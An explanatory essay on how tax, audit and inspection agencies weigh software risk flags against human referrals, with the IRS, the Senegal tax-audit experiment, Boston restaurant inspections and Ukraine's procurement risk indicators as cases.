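# How oversight bodies weigh machine-generated and human-generated warnings

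## How a warning becomes a finding

Oversight bodies, such as tax authorities, labour inspectorates, public auditors and anti-fraud offices, check whether others follow the rules. They can examine only a small part of what they oversee, so they depend on warnings, meaning any sign of a possible problem that reaches them. Many warnings come from people, as when an employee writes a letter, an inspector notices something odd on a visit, or another agency passes on a name. Others come from software. The US federal tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has scored tax returns by formula since 1969. A body that receives both kinds of warning has to decide how much weight to give each.

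A flag is a warning that software produces. A referral is a warning that a person raises, such as an analyst, inspector, employee or complainant. A triage tool is software that selects or ranks files for human attention. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, uses a broader term in *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024). It defines an "algorithmic tool" as a computer-based process that applies rules, or inferences from data, to make or support decisions. A finding is a formal conclusion with legal or administrative effect, such as a violation, a debt or a rating.

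### From detection to appeal

Suppose a self-employed plumber in the United States files a tax return with a modest income and very large van expenses. An IRS formula called the discriminant function (DIF) estimates how likely a return is to be wrong, and the plumber's score passes the threshold for closer attention. Scoring is one method of detection. *IRS Return Selection* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists seven sources of potential audits, including computer programs, data matching, random selection and referrals. If a former assistant also writes to the IRS about cash jobs, the plumber's file contains both a flag from the formula and a referral.

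The next step is triage, or deciding whether the return warrants an audit and which lines to question. IRS staff used to do this by hand for returns that DIF had picked out. A machine-learning model now does it, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury inspectorate that oversees the IRS. The model forwards the three most suspicious issues with the return, and the examiner may drop any of them or add others.

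A manager then decides whether to open a case, but most flags never get that far. GAO reported that 1,552,714 individual returns scored above the DIF threshold in fiscal year 2013. Reviewers looked at 151,836 of them, about a tenth, and sent 138,886 on for assignment. Managers selected 77,446 for audit, about one in twenty of the returns originally flagged.

Once the case is open, the auditor collects evidence, which for the plumber means invoices, bank statements and a mileage log. The plumber should also get a chance to reply before anyone reaches a conclusion. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013* (2013), as adopted, set out how OLAF, the European Union's anti-fraud office, should handle this step. OLAF was to invite the person to comment, provide a summary of the facts, normally allow at least ten working days for an answer, and mention the comments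 in its final report.

The finding is often a dull document, such as the form in the plumber's case that lists each adjustment to taxable income and its amount. An appeal moves the dispute to someone who did not make the finding, usually a higher office or a court. Some bodies have a separate route for complaints about procedure. OLAF has a Controller of procedural guarantees, who writes in *OLAF’s Controller of Procedural Guarantees in the Twilight Zone* of giving special attention to each person's right to have their case handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time.

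Not every file passes through all of these stages. The IRS division that audits claims for refundable tax credits relies mainly on the Dependent Database, a system that checks returns against records of child custody and births. GAO found that this tool selected more than 516,000 of the division's audits in 2014, about 59 percent of the total, and that the division's computer systems send notices to taxpayers automatically. If the taxpayer does not answer and the IRS has not yet paid the refund, the IRS withholds it and records a change to the return. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that taxpayers did not respond in between 25 and 36 percent of this tool's audits in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, so in those cases a flag became a finding without anyone seeing the taxpayer's evidence.

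### Four kinds of weight

A warning's weight is its influence on what happens next. There are four kinds of weight, and a warning may have a lot of one and none of another. A hypothetical labour inspectorate, with more building sites than it can visit, will illustrate all four.

An inspection agency's software scores every site overnight. The inspector drives to the top-scoring site on Monday, and a site with a middling score waits until spring. How machine and human warnings are ranked against each other depends on the rules of the queue. In 1999 GAO described an IRS policy that let staff select a return from a referral if they could show that it had greater audit potential than a return picked by DIF, the IRS's scoring formula.

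The second kind affects the decision to open a case. The inspectorate might be required to open a case for every signed complaint from a worker, while a high score only puts the site on a list for someone to consider. A flag from the Dependent Database, by contrast, can start an audit by itself.

Machine and human warnings can also differ in whether officials must give reasons for dismissing them. An inspector who drops a flagged site must type an explanation before the system will close the file, while one who ignores an anonymous phone call doesn't have to write anything. This difference may matter a good deal, because an official short of time could follow a flag simply to avoid the paperwork of overriding it. In 2015, GAO found that some IRS selection programmes required staff to record why they had dropped a return, but the main programme for field audits required only a manager's stamp.

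The last consideration is how strong the warning is as evidence. When the inspectorate fines a contractor over a missing guardrail, it relies on a photograph and the foreman's statement. A risk score of 87 means that the site resembles others where inspectors found problems, but it does not prove that this scaffold had no guardrail.

An agency can decide separately how much a warning counts in selecting a case and how much it counts in assessing it. The IRS uses one model to pick out mid-sized corporate returns that look anomalous, but TIGTA notes that the staff who then assess the returns do not see the scores. The model's output therefore determines which returns they review but plays no further part. ACUS considers the position of the person under investigation and recommends that agencies disclose when a tool gave them a meaningful basis for an action.

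### What the base rate does to a good tool

The weight a warning deserves depends partly on how often such warnings are right. Precision, the share of warnings that prove correct when checked, can be low even for a tool that sounds excellent.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 files, 1,000 contain violations. A tool catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean files. It therefore produces 900 true flags and 4,950 false ones, more than five times as many. Staff who know the files make 500 referrals, of which 200 are right.

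| | Flags | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 5,850 | 500 |
| Correct | 900 | 200 |
| Wrong | 4,950 | 300 |
| Precision | about 15% | 40% |
| Share of all violations reached | 90% | 20% |
| Files to open per violation found | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The tool's low precision comes mostly from the rarity of violations. Write b for the base rate (the share of files that contain a violation), c for the share of violations that the tool catches and w for the share of clean files that it wrongly flags. Then

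precision = (c × b) / (c × b + w × (1 − b)).

If 1 percent of files contain a violation, the tool's precision is 15 percent, meaning that 15 percent of the files it flags actually contain one. The same tool's precision rises to 67 percent if one file in ten contains a violation, and falls below 2 percent if one in a thousand does. A precision figure therefore means little unless the report also gives the base rate of violations in the files the tool checked.

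Which source is better depends on how many files the body can open. If it can open only 500, it finds 200 violations by following the referrals and about 77 by taking 500 flags at random. If it can open 6,000, the flags lead to 900 violations and the referrals still lead to 200. The referrals are the better use of limited time, but a body that relied on them alone would miss four in five violations.

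Two things weaken even this modest comparison. First, most triage tools produce a score, and the 500 highest-scoring files may well contain far more violations than 500 flags drawn at random, perhaps more than the referrals do. Second, the two sources may overlap. If staff refer only violations the tool has also flagged, their referrals add none to the 900. If they catch violations it misses, by noticing a forged signature or a frightened employee, they could add as many as 100. Agreement between the sources can also be stronger evidence than either alone. If the two err independently, about 195 files would carry both a flag and a referral, and 180 of those would contain a violation, a precision of 92 percent. Real sources are rarely independent (staff may have read the score before they made the referral), so that figure is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

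Counting violations also treats them all as equal. TIGTA reports that a pilot of a new IRS model for selecting individual returns suggested the model would bring in more additional tax per hour of audit work but also lead to more audits that ended with no change to the return. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one values revenue against the trouble caused to people who had done nothing wrong. IRS management had not decided whether to deploy the model when TIGTA's report appeared.

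### Only the opened files count

In the invented example, we know how many violations the 100,000 files contain. A real inspectorate learns the truth only about the files it opens, and it opens them because of a warning. This is selective verification, which statisticians usually call selective labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe it as a selection bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve.

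Suppose a cautious head of unit reads the 500 referrals in the example and follows up only the 200 that look strongest, of which 140 prove right. The annual report can now claim a precision of 70 percent, although the staff are no better at spotting violations than before. The 300 referrals that were not followed up still contain 60 violations that will not appear in any statistic. The body checks all of the tool's flags, so the tool's published precision is 15 percent. The two published rates would exaggerate the difference between human and machine, because the head of unit's selection raised the human rate. Nobody could calculate the tool's 90 percent catch rate, because more than 93,000 files carry no warning and are never opened.

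In medicine this problem has an older name, verification bias, and it can do more than inflate a model's score. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a patient with the bad outcome above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. The drop is not a like-for-like measurement, because the outcome was a procedure to restore blood flow for tested patients and a serious cardiac event within 30 days for untested ones.

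Their explanation also fits inspection well, though this is an inference. Doctors send some patients with a harmless-looking trace for testing because of symptoms or blood results that the model is not given, and those patients are often ill. A model trained only on tested patients therefore learns to associate harmless-looking traces with disease. If an inspectorate opens tidy files only after a credible tip, its software could likewise learn to wrongly associate tidy files with problems.

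Statistics can partly repair this afterwards. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the case in which the person who selects files knows things that the data do not contain. In that case, without further assumptions, the method gives only partial answers about performance. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between officials. Where a strict inspector opens the sort of file that a lenient one drops, the strict inspector's results give some information about the files the lenient one left unopened. This approach gives an exact answer only under demanding conditions.

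The more direct remedy is to select some files for review without relying on warnings. The IRS does this through its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns and lets staff drop a selected return only on narrow grounds, such as a death or a natural disaster. According to GAO, the program selected 13,449 returns for field audit in fiscal year 2013. TIGTA reports that the agency has also begun to review a sample of large partnership returns in which its model had detected no risk. Such checks are easy to cut because they take staff time and mostly turn up nothing, but without them an oversight body cannot directly see what its warnings miss.

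Official hit rates can also mislead because of what they count as a hit. The IRS judges its selection of returns to audit largely by the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the return unchanged, and it counts the unanswered audits described above as changes. GAO warned that this may make selection look more accurate than it is. Because planners use past results to choose future audits, it may also steer audits towards people who do not answer letters. IRS officials replied that earlier research did not suggest that many of the taxpayers who did not respond had been entitled to the credit, but they accepted GAO's recommendation to calculate the rate without such cases.

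There is also no firm human baseline for comparison. Different IRS employees classified the same pool of returns differently, which was one reason the agency automated classification. Yet TIGTA concluded that the IRS could not readily show that its models did better than the methods they replaced.

### Three ways to misjudge advice

An oversight body that knew the precision of every source would still depend on officials to use the warnings sensibly. Researchers have tested civil servants and auditors for three habits that make this harder.

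Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it adequately. For example, an inspector might sign off on a flagged violation without reading it, or ignore an obvious hazard because the software gave the site a low score. ACUS identifies a related institutional risk, that staff will hand over too much of the decision to the system. A legal requirement for human review does little to prevent this if the reviewer merely clicks "confirm".

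Algorithm aversion is discounting a machine's advice more than equally good human advice. An official who trusts human referrals that are right 40 percent of the time over machine flags that are right 15 percent of the time is responding to the difference in accuracy, not showing algorithm aversion. Evidence of aversion would have to show that officials trust flags less than referrals of the same quality.

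Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes and ignoring it otherwise. It is the hardest of the three to spot from totals. For example, an inspector who accepts half of all flags looks balanced, but sorting the flags by contractor could show that every accepted flag concerns a firm the inspector already distrusted.

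## Tax audits in Senegal and restaurant inspections in Boston

To compare flags with referrals fairly, an agency has to follow up many of both. Senegal's tax administration, the DGID, started doing this in 2018. Until then, its staff had chosen every firm they audited. In *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas (2018) wrote that inspectors who choose freely can use what they know about local firms, but can also misjudge, play favourites or take bribes. Bachas and three other economists, Anne Brockmeyer, Alipio Ferreira and Bassirou Sarr, worked with the DGID to choose half of each year's audits by formula and leave the other half to inspectors.

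*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer et al., 2025) reports that in Senegal, the tax cases a formula selected were 17 percentage points less likely to lead to an audit than the half that inspectors selected, and yielded 47 percent less detected evasion. In a Boston pilot, however, the restaurants that a computed ranking placed at the top had over 50 percent more violations than those the inspectors ranked highest. In both places, inspectors were less willing to pursue cases they had not picked themselves, which makes the Senegalese result harder to interpret.

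### How the Senegalese score worked

The DGID conducts two kinds of audit. In a desk audit, a single inspector reviews a firm's returns at the office, and the firm may never hear about it. In a full audit, a team visits the firm's premises, may collect information there for several weeks, and can request documents for up to 12 months.

Under the old system, each tax unit proposed firms for audit at the start of the year. For a full audit, inspectors filled in a standard form with the firm's audit history, turnover and profit margin, and a committee in the Director-General's office accepted most of the proposals. For a desk audit, inspectors just suggested names to their director. Each proposal was a referral, though an unusual one, because the inspector who made it often carried out the audit too.

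*How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the economists' alternative, a risk score that combined two kinds of indicators. Discrepancy indicators compare what a firm declares with what others report about it. For example, an importer might declare sales far below what its customs records imply. Anomaly indicators compare the firm with others of similar size in the same sector to detect irregularities such as an unusually low profit margin. The last version of the score had four discrepancy indicators and six anomaly indicators.

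A discrepancy earned between one and ten points, depending on its size relative to other firms' discrepancies. An anomaly earned one point if the firm was in the most extreme tenth of its peer group. The economists multiplied these points by weights and added up the last four years, with slightly more weight on recent ones:

score = sum over years of [year weight × sum over indicators of (indicator weight × points)].

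With made-up weights of 2 for a discrepancy and 1 for an anomaly, a firm with a nine-point discrepancy and one anomaly would score 2 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 19 for the year. Discrepancies count for more by design, because a mismatch with customs data is harder to explain innocently than a low margin, which may only mean a bad year or a poor manager.

The economists set the weights using their own judgement because they had too few digitised audit results to train a model well and wanted inspectors to understand why a firm was on the list. Early on, they tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and it predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simple indicators.

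The score's weak point was that third-party data covered only about 28 percent of taxpayers, and large firms more often than small ones. For many firms, there was therefore little data for the discrepancy indicators, on which the score relied most.

### Two lists, one group of inspectors

Inspectors first proposed firms to audit, without seeing the score. The economists then ranked the firms in each tax office and selected the same number from the top. If a firm was already on the inspectors' list, they took the next one down instead. A committee reviewed all the selections and removed some recently audited firms and a few state-owned companies.

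*Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, the trial's public registration (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), lists 317 planned full audits and 798 planned desk audits. For the full audits, the score selected 167 firms and the tax authority 166, with 16 firms selected by both. Of the desk audits, 285 came from the score alone, 278 from the tax authority alone, 33 from both and 202 from a random draw.

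The formula and the inspectors each produced a list of their top choices for audit; firms were not randomly assigned between them. The economists compared the average results of the two lists, allowing for differences between years and tax offices. This answers a manager's practical question of what would happen if one list replaced the other, but it combines the effects of every difference between cases an inspector chose and cases that came from elsewhere.

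Inspectors' spreadsheets marked both the cases selected by the risk score and the randomly selected ones as "New methods", so in desk audits they couldn't tell a high-risk firm from a random one. Full audits had no random cases, so inspectors could tell from the label that the score had selected the firm. They also had a note explaining the indicators, and for each full audit selected by the score they received the three main reasons for its selection.

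The economists tried to have both lists treated equally. They put each inspector's desk audits in random order and suggested that offices alternate between the two sources for full audits. The Director-General signed a guideline urging staff to follow the order, but nobody could enforce it. The registration also lists an inspector's bonus among the financial results of an audit, so inspectors may have had a personal reason to start with the firms that looked most lucrative.

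The economists recorded whether an inspector started each case, what it uncovered and how long it took. They also asked inspectors how difficult the audit had been. They surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of which had recently been audited, about corruption and their own experience. The registration lists reports of bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion among the survey's measures.

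### Figures that changed between versions

Reports of this experiment give contradictory results. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021), in *How to target enforcement at scale?*, reported that both methods uncovered equivalent rates of evasion and that the inspectors chose larger firms. The January 2022 draft kept that conclusion. Brockmeyer wrote in a 2024 seminar abstract that the two lists led to similar amounts of detected evasion. The large gap was first reported in 2025, and its reported size has changed since.

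| Version | Score's cases compared with inspectors': audits | Score's cases compared with inspectors': evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Bachas and colleagues, draft of January 2022 | 4 points less likely to start | equivalent rates |
| Brockmeyer, abstract of 2024 | less likely to take place | similar amount |
| Bachas and colleagues, CEPR version, 2025 | 18 points less likely to take place | 89% less |
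| Bachas and colleagues, World Bank version as revised in 2026 | 17 points less likely to take place | 47% less |

The figures of 17 points and 47 percent are the current ones. The World Bank published the paper in September 2025, and in a copy of the abstract from January 2026, Bachas and colleagues still report 18 points and 89 percent. The newer figures appear in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), which the World Bank last modified in February 2026, and in the Bank's abstract as listed in May. The version from the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, has the older figures.

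Better data probably explain why the 2022 draft found no difference and the 2025 paper found a large one. The draft relied on partial records of audit outcomes. Bachas and colleagues called its results preliminary and said they would replace the records with manually digitised ones, which they considered more complete. The 2025 paper uses newly digitised data.

The fall from 89 to 47 percent has no such explanation. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code for the World Bank on the third submission of the package. They reproduced every table and figure in the main text and ten more from the appendix, which shows that the current numbers follow from the data and the code. Their report does not explain the change. The new figures appeared around the time of this review, so they may reflect a correction made during it, but that is only a guess.

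Percentages of this kind can also depend on the units used in the analysis. The registered plan was to analyse amounts in several forms, including logarithms and a similar transformation that can handle zeros. Suppose inspectors detect 10 million francs in each of 60 of the 100 cases they chose and 43 of the 100 cases the score selected, and nothing in the rest. The average for the score's cases is 28 percent lower. A regression on the logarithm of one plus the amount would put the gap at about 94 percent if the amounts are in francs, and at about 33 percent if they are in millions of francs. It is unknown whether a choice like this explains the revision, but this sensitivity is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its exact size.

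### Cost, corruption and a better algorithm

Audits selected by the score were less cost-effective, according to Bachas and colleagues. Brockmeyer had reported in 2024 that they were faster and needed fewer staff. Both can be true, because an audit that takes half the time is still less cost-effective if it finds less than half as much.

Bachas and colleagues found no reduction in corruption when a formula selected firms for audit, even though inspectors could no longer pick a firm to extract a bribe or spare one in return for a favour. One possible reason is that the formula changed only which firms were on the list, while the same inspectors still met the firms and decided what to write down. Firms may also be reluctant to admit to bribes in a survey, so the measure could miss some corruption.

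The economists tested whether their formula was too crude by estimating how much evasion a machine-learning algorithm would have uncovered, and concluded that it would have raised the total only moderately. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) identify the algorithm as a random forest in *README*, the guide to their code. The estimate is evidence against the idea that a more sophisticated model would have reversed the result with the same data. It is weaker evidence about algorithms in general, because the forest could be trained only on firms that inspectors had audited (the problem of selective verification), and the evasion recorded for those firms depends partly on how hard the inspectors looked.

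### Superior knowledge or neglect

The inspectors' list may have done better because the inspectors knew things about firms that the data did not contain. Or they may have put less work into cases they hadn't chosen, in which case the comparison was not a fair test of the score.

Inspectors' neglect of the score's cases could account for part of the 47 percent shortfall. This estimate assumes that the 47 percent compares average amounts over all the cases on each list, with an audit that never happened counted as zero. If inspectors carried out 60 percent of their own cases, they carried out 43 percent of the score's. The score's list would then have brought in 28 percent less if completed audits from both lists had been equally productive. For the shortfall to reach 47 percent, completed audits from the score's list must also have found about 26 percent less on average than those from the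 inspectors' list.

Missing audits could explain the entire shortfall only if inspectors carried out about 36 percent of their own cases. This is possible, since staff completed only part of the 2019 programme. Even a lower yield per audit would not prove superior knowledge, because an inspector who makes little effort will also find less.

Several results point towards neglect. In the 2022 draft, the gap in starting audits persisted among firms of almost every size. Brockmeyer later reported that the firms' observable characteristics could not explain it. The economists had also given inspectors the main risk indicators or a tidy spreadsheet of the firm's data for a random subset of desk audits, whichever list the audits came from. In the 2022 draft, this made inspectors more likely to start those audits but did not significantly improve what they found. So reluctance to do the groundwork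 may have been part of the problem.

Other evidence fits the view that inspectors knew more. According to the same draft, the score was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion where third-party data existed and less likely where it did not, as one would expect if inspectors' knowledge filled gaps in the files. The modest gain from machine learning also fits, because it suggests that the available data contained little more to find. But neglect could produce a similar pattern if inspectors gave up sooner on cases with thin files.

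Cases may also have been poorly matched to inspectors. Inspectors proposed desk audits for themselves and tended to specialise by sector or district, while a computer randomly assigned the score's cases within each office, so an inspector who knew the building trade could be assigned a dentist. An experiment in Peru suggests that who gets a case can by itself affect how the work is done. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied an environmental enforcement agency in which either managers or an algorithm drew up analysts' case lists. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points.

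The published interpretations differ. Bachas and colleagues consider their results consistent with inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The International Growth Centre (IGC), which funds economic research on developing countries, calls implementation the main bottleneck. It attributes the earlier 18-point gap to full audits, where the label revealed which cases the score had selected. It also reports that firms rated audits selected by the score less favourably.

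Giving half of the programme to this score, while leaving inspectors free to ignore it, led to less detected evasion. The data don't show how much evasion the score's cases would have revealed if inspectors had pursued them as energetically as the cases they chose themselves. Comparing the score's cases with the random desk audits helps a little, because both carried the same label, but it measures the score against chance rather than against the inspectors' own choices.

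A cleaner test would have each inspector audit firms picked by a colleague, mixed with firms selected using the score and without labels. Neither group would then have the advantage of being the inspector's own choice, so a difference in results would be much stronger evidence of whether the inspectors' selections or the score's are better.

### Restaurants in Boston

Boston's Inspectional Services Department normally lets its inspectors decide which restaurants to visit. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, evaluated a pilot that compared the inspectors' judgement with two algorithms. Inspectors ranked restaurants by how likely they thought violations were. A "data-poor" algorithm ranked them by their average number of past violations. A "data-rich" algorithm used a random forest to combine past violations with data from the review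 website Yelp.

Over four two-week periods, the department took the top restaurants from each ranking, shuffled them and gave them to inspectors as lists. Inspectors had also supplied their own rankings, so the researchers could compare the inspectors' predictions with the algorithms' and with where the inspectors actually went.

Restaurants chosen by the algorithms had over 50 percent more violations than those chosen by inspectors. The average of past violations did nearly as well as the random forest. Two of the researchers had consulted for Yelp, which also supplied data, but the finding that Yelp's data added so little does not favor the company.

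Inspectors nevertheless visited the algorithms' top-ranked restaurants only half as often as their own. Suppose the three lists are equally long and do not overlap, and index violations so that restaurants on the inspectors' list average 100 and those on the algorithms' lists average 150. Half of all visits then go to the inspectors' own picks, and the average across visits is 125. Visiting only the algorithms' picks would have raised it to 150, so the overrides lose half of the possible improvement.

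Overrides might still make sense if inspectors had goals other than finding the most violations. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether the overrides saved travel, caught up on overdue visits, or directed attention to serious violations or popular restaurants, and found little sign of any of these. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that inspectors overrode the lists partly to serve other goals of the department, but concludes that outcomes did not improve.

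Glaeser and colleagues found tentative evidence that inspectors rejected recommended restaurants that did not fit their own rules of thumb about which places have violations. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation for the rejections, because the department did not tell inspectors that algorithms had produced the recommendations. Cosy relations with owners are also a doubtful explanation, since inspectors moved to a different neighbourhood every two years.

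Selective verification may have inflated the 50 percent figure. If inspectors skipped most of the algorithms' suggestions but visited the restaurants that looked worst, the algorithms would seem better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found little evidence that this could explain the whole gap, but it could still explain part of it. The pilot was also short and covered a single department.

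To see whether Boston was unusual, the researchers interviewed officials elsewhere, reaching 29 departments covering 37 cities by 2022. A few had tried algorithms, but none had kept them. Every department gave its inspectors considerable freedom to set priorities. Those that had never used an algorithm mostly said they lacked the data or the technical skill, although in Boston a simple average of past violations provided most of the algorithm's benefit.

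### Officials who value property

Official discretion did badly in another study involving the DGID. When Senegal set up its first digital property-tax register, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (Sarr also worked on the audit experiment) randomly assigned neighbourhoods to different ways of valuing property. In some, officials decided the value. In others, officials recorded features of the building and an algorithm calculated the value. Another method used a rule with no input from officials. The researchers then compared the results with market values from licensed assessors.

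Officials with full discretion undervalued property, especially expensive property. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2024), in *Discretion versus Algorithms*, report that the median tax rate was 3.8 percent for the cheapest fifth of properties, when the tax code called for 4.4 percent, and 1.7 percent for the most expensive fifth, when it called for 8.6 percent. The gap narrowed when officials recorded property features for the algorithm, but the algorithmic rule that didn't involve officials was the most accurate and the fairest.

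In the latest version of *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) attribute the errors to officials' limited knowledge and reject collusion with rich owners as an explanation. The earlier abstract said officials knew little about high-end property and also mentioned their ideas of fairness. Taxpayers facing the same bill did not mind whether an algorithm had set it.

Valuing property is a different task from choosing whom to audit. Officials valued every property they were given, so they could not improve their results by skipping difficult ones. The comparison is therefore easier to interpret than the audit experiment, and it shows that staff in the same administration can have useful private knowledge for one job and very little for another.

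### Why the inspectors did better in Senegal

The researchers' choice of outcome measure is part of the answer. In Boston, the algorithms were designed to predict violations and were judged by violations. In Senegal, the score was designed to flag irregular returns, but the headline result is about money. Inspectors preferred large firms, and the firms they selected reported 50 to 80 percent more revenue than those the score selected. For example, a firm that hides 2 percent of its 2 billion francs in sales conceals 40 million, while one that hides 10 percent of its 200 million conceals 20 million. A score that ranks the smaller firm first picks the one hiding a larger share of its sales, but does worse when judged by revenue.

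Data quality matters too, and the Senegalese experiment provides some evidence for this. Boston had a record of each restaurant's past violations, which predicted the results of the next visit well. The DGID had few digitised audit results and external data on a minority of firms. Where such data existed, the score compared well with the inspectors in the 2022 draft. Audits of lawyers, notaries, doctors and other liberal professionals also yielded significantly more as a share of turnover when the score had selected them. These early results come from incomplete records, so they support the explanation but do not prove it.

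The kind of violation also affects how useful a warning is. A restaurant inspector can see many violations in one visit, but a tax inspector has to build a case from documents, send the firm a notice and consider its reply before confirming the amount, so a flag may point to a real problem that nobody can prove. IGC describes this problem in an Indian state, where machine learning identified ghost firms accurately but did not necessarily improve enforcement, because the signs it relied on did not match the grounds for legal action.

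Inspectors' private knowledge probably differed as well. Those in Senegal specialised by sector or area, while Boston's moved every two years and had less time to learn about particular businesses. The property-tax study fits this pattern, since officials made their largest valuation errors on the expensive homes they knew least about. No experiment varied how well inspectors knew the businesses they covered, so how much this difference mattered is a matter of judgement.

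These differences make the opposite results unsurprising, but we can't tell from them how much each one contributed, or how much of Senegal's gap came from neglect. Boston's inspectors weren't told that a machine had made their recommendations, and they still passed over good ones. An official who leaves a flag unopened may likewise prefer his own list. If the agency blames algorithm aversion, it could spend a lot of effort explaining the software to people who never objected to it.

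## Procurement monitoring in Ukraine

Ukraine regulates the use of software warnings in more detail than Senegal or Boston, where inspectors could ignore the software's picks with little consequence. Its procurement law lists the grounds on which auditors may check a public purchase, and a Finance Ministry order sets how flagged purchases are ranked. But only one in five checks resulted from a flag in 2020, and only one in seventy in 2022.

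Ukraine's State Audit Service monitors purchases in Prozorro, the online system in which public bodies announce tenders, receive bids and publish contracts. The OECD's *Improving the effectiveness of control and audit in building public integrity* describes the service as a central inspection body responsible for detecting financial violations. Each monitoring covers one purchase and can begin while the tender is open, early enough to stop a bad contract, or later, while the supplier is delivering.

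TI Ukraine, the national branch of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, calculated in a 2023 study that the State Audit Service monitored about 4 percent of the eligible lots announced in each year from 2020 to 2022. (A lot is a part of a tender with its own contract.) Those lots made up between 15 and 25 percent of the total expected value, so the auditors tended to choose larger purchases.

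### Five grounds for a monitoring

Article 8 of the procurement law requires at least one of five grounds:

- data from automatic risk indicators
- information from public authorities, including members of parliament and local councils
- media reports
- signs of a violation that the auditors themselves find in Prozorro
- information from civic associations

The indicators produce flags, and the other four grounds are referrals. Article 8 does not rank the five grounds, and a monitoring can be based on several at once.

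A bidder's complaint to the auditors is not a legal ground for a monitoring, although a losing bidder has often read the tender documents more closely than anyone else. Bidders can instead challenge a tender before the Antimonopoly Committee, which hears procurement appeals. Audit officials told TI Ukraine that they still read bidders' letters and look at the tenders, but have to record the resulting cases as self-initiated. Some bidders have set up civic organisations so that their complaints fall under a recognised ground.

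### How Order 476 builds the queue

Order 476 of 27 September 2024 sets out the rules for the flags in two parts. The Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Методика визначення автоматичних індикаторів ризиків* (2024), the methodology, covers how to define indicators, and *Порядок застосування автоматичних індикаторів ризиків* (2024), the procedure, covers how auditors use them.

An indicator is a criterion with preset parameters that identifies purchases showing signs of a violation. Software calculates the indicators in real time from Prozorro data, and may also use state registers and databases open to the auditors. The calculation can cover a single purchase or several over a period. Events in Prozorro, such as the publication of a decision, switch an indicator on or off. The system then places the flagged purchase in the auditors' online account and records when the event happened and when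 the purchase appeared there.

Each indicator has a high, medium or low priority, depending on how much the suspected violation could affect the result of the purchase. The software also counts how many indicators a purchase has triggered and gives it a rank, from rank 1 for four or more to rank 4 for just one. Rank and priority together determine the order in which auditors should consider the flagged purchases:

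| Place in the order | Indicators triggered | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| First | four or more (rank 1) | at least one high |
| Second | three (rank 2) | at least one high |
| Third | two (rank 3) | at least one high |
| Fourth | one (rank 4) | high |
| Fifth | two or more (ranks 1 to 3) | only medium or low |
| None | one (rank 4) | medium or low |

A single high-priority indicator therefore outranks any number of lower-priority ones. The last row covers purchases with one medium or low indicator, which are on the list of risky purchases but belong to none of the five tiers.

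The software cannot open a monitoring. The head of the audit body, a deputy or someone the head has authorised must decide whether to open one, and also considers the purchase's source of funding and expected value. The official can apply further criteria if the flagged purchases, together with monitorings on other grounds, would exceed the target for the audit body's work set in its budget documents. These criteria favour the most expensive purchases, those funded under international agreements, goods and works for reconstruction, and buyers that are natural monopolies. Recently announced purchases also take priority.

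Order 476 ranks flags only against other flags. It does not reserve a share of monitorings for flagged purchases, so an audit office could fill most of its target with cases its own staff had found. It also does not require officials to give reasons for passing over a flagged purchase. The indicators therefore carry a good deal of weight in the order in which officials look at flagged purchases, but much less in the decision to open a case.

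### A boiler tender in the queue

The methodology names no indicators. TI Ukraine lists eleven that the state enterprise running Prozorro had developed by 2023. They were not official grounds for monitoring at the time and had no priorities, so the priorities in this invented example are assumptions.

A town council invites bids to replace the boilers in its schools, with an expected value of 30 million hryvnias (UAH). Three firms bid, and the council rejects the two cheaper offers, signs with the third firm and gives it three weeks to finish. Three of the indicators would switch on, judging by their names: one for works tenders in which the buyer rejected everyone except the winner, one for rejecting at least two bidders, and one for an unusually short deadline for works. Three indicators give the tender rank 2, and if at least one of them has high priority, the tender is in the second tier.

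One of the rejected firms then appeals to the Antimonopoly Committee and wins, but the council ignores the decision. Failure to comply with an appeal decision is another indicator, so the tender now has four and moves to the first tier. The firm could not have triggered monitoring by writing to the auditors, but its appeal helped raise the tender's priority.

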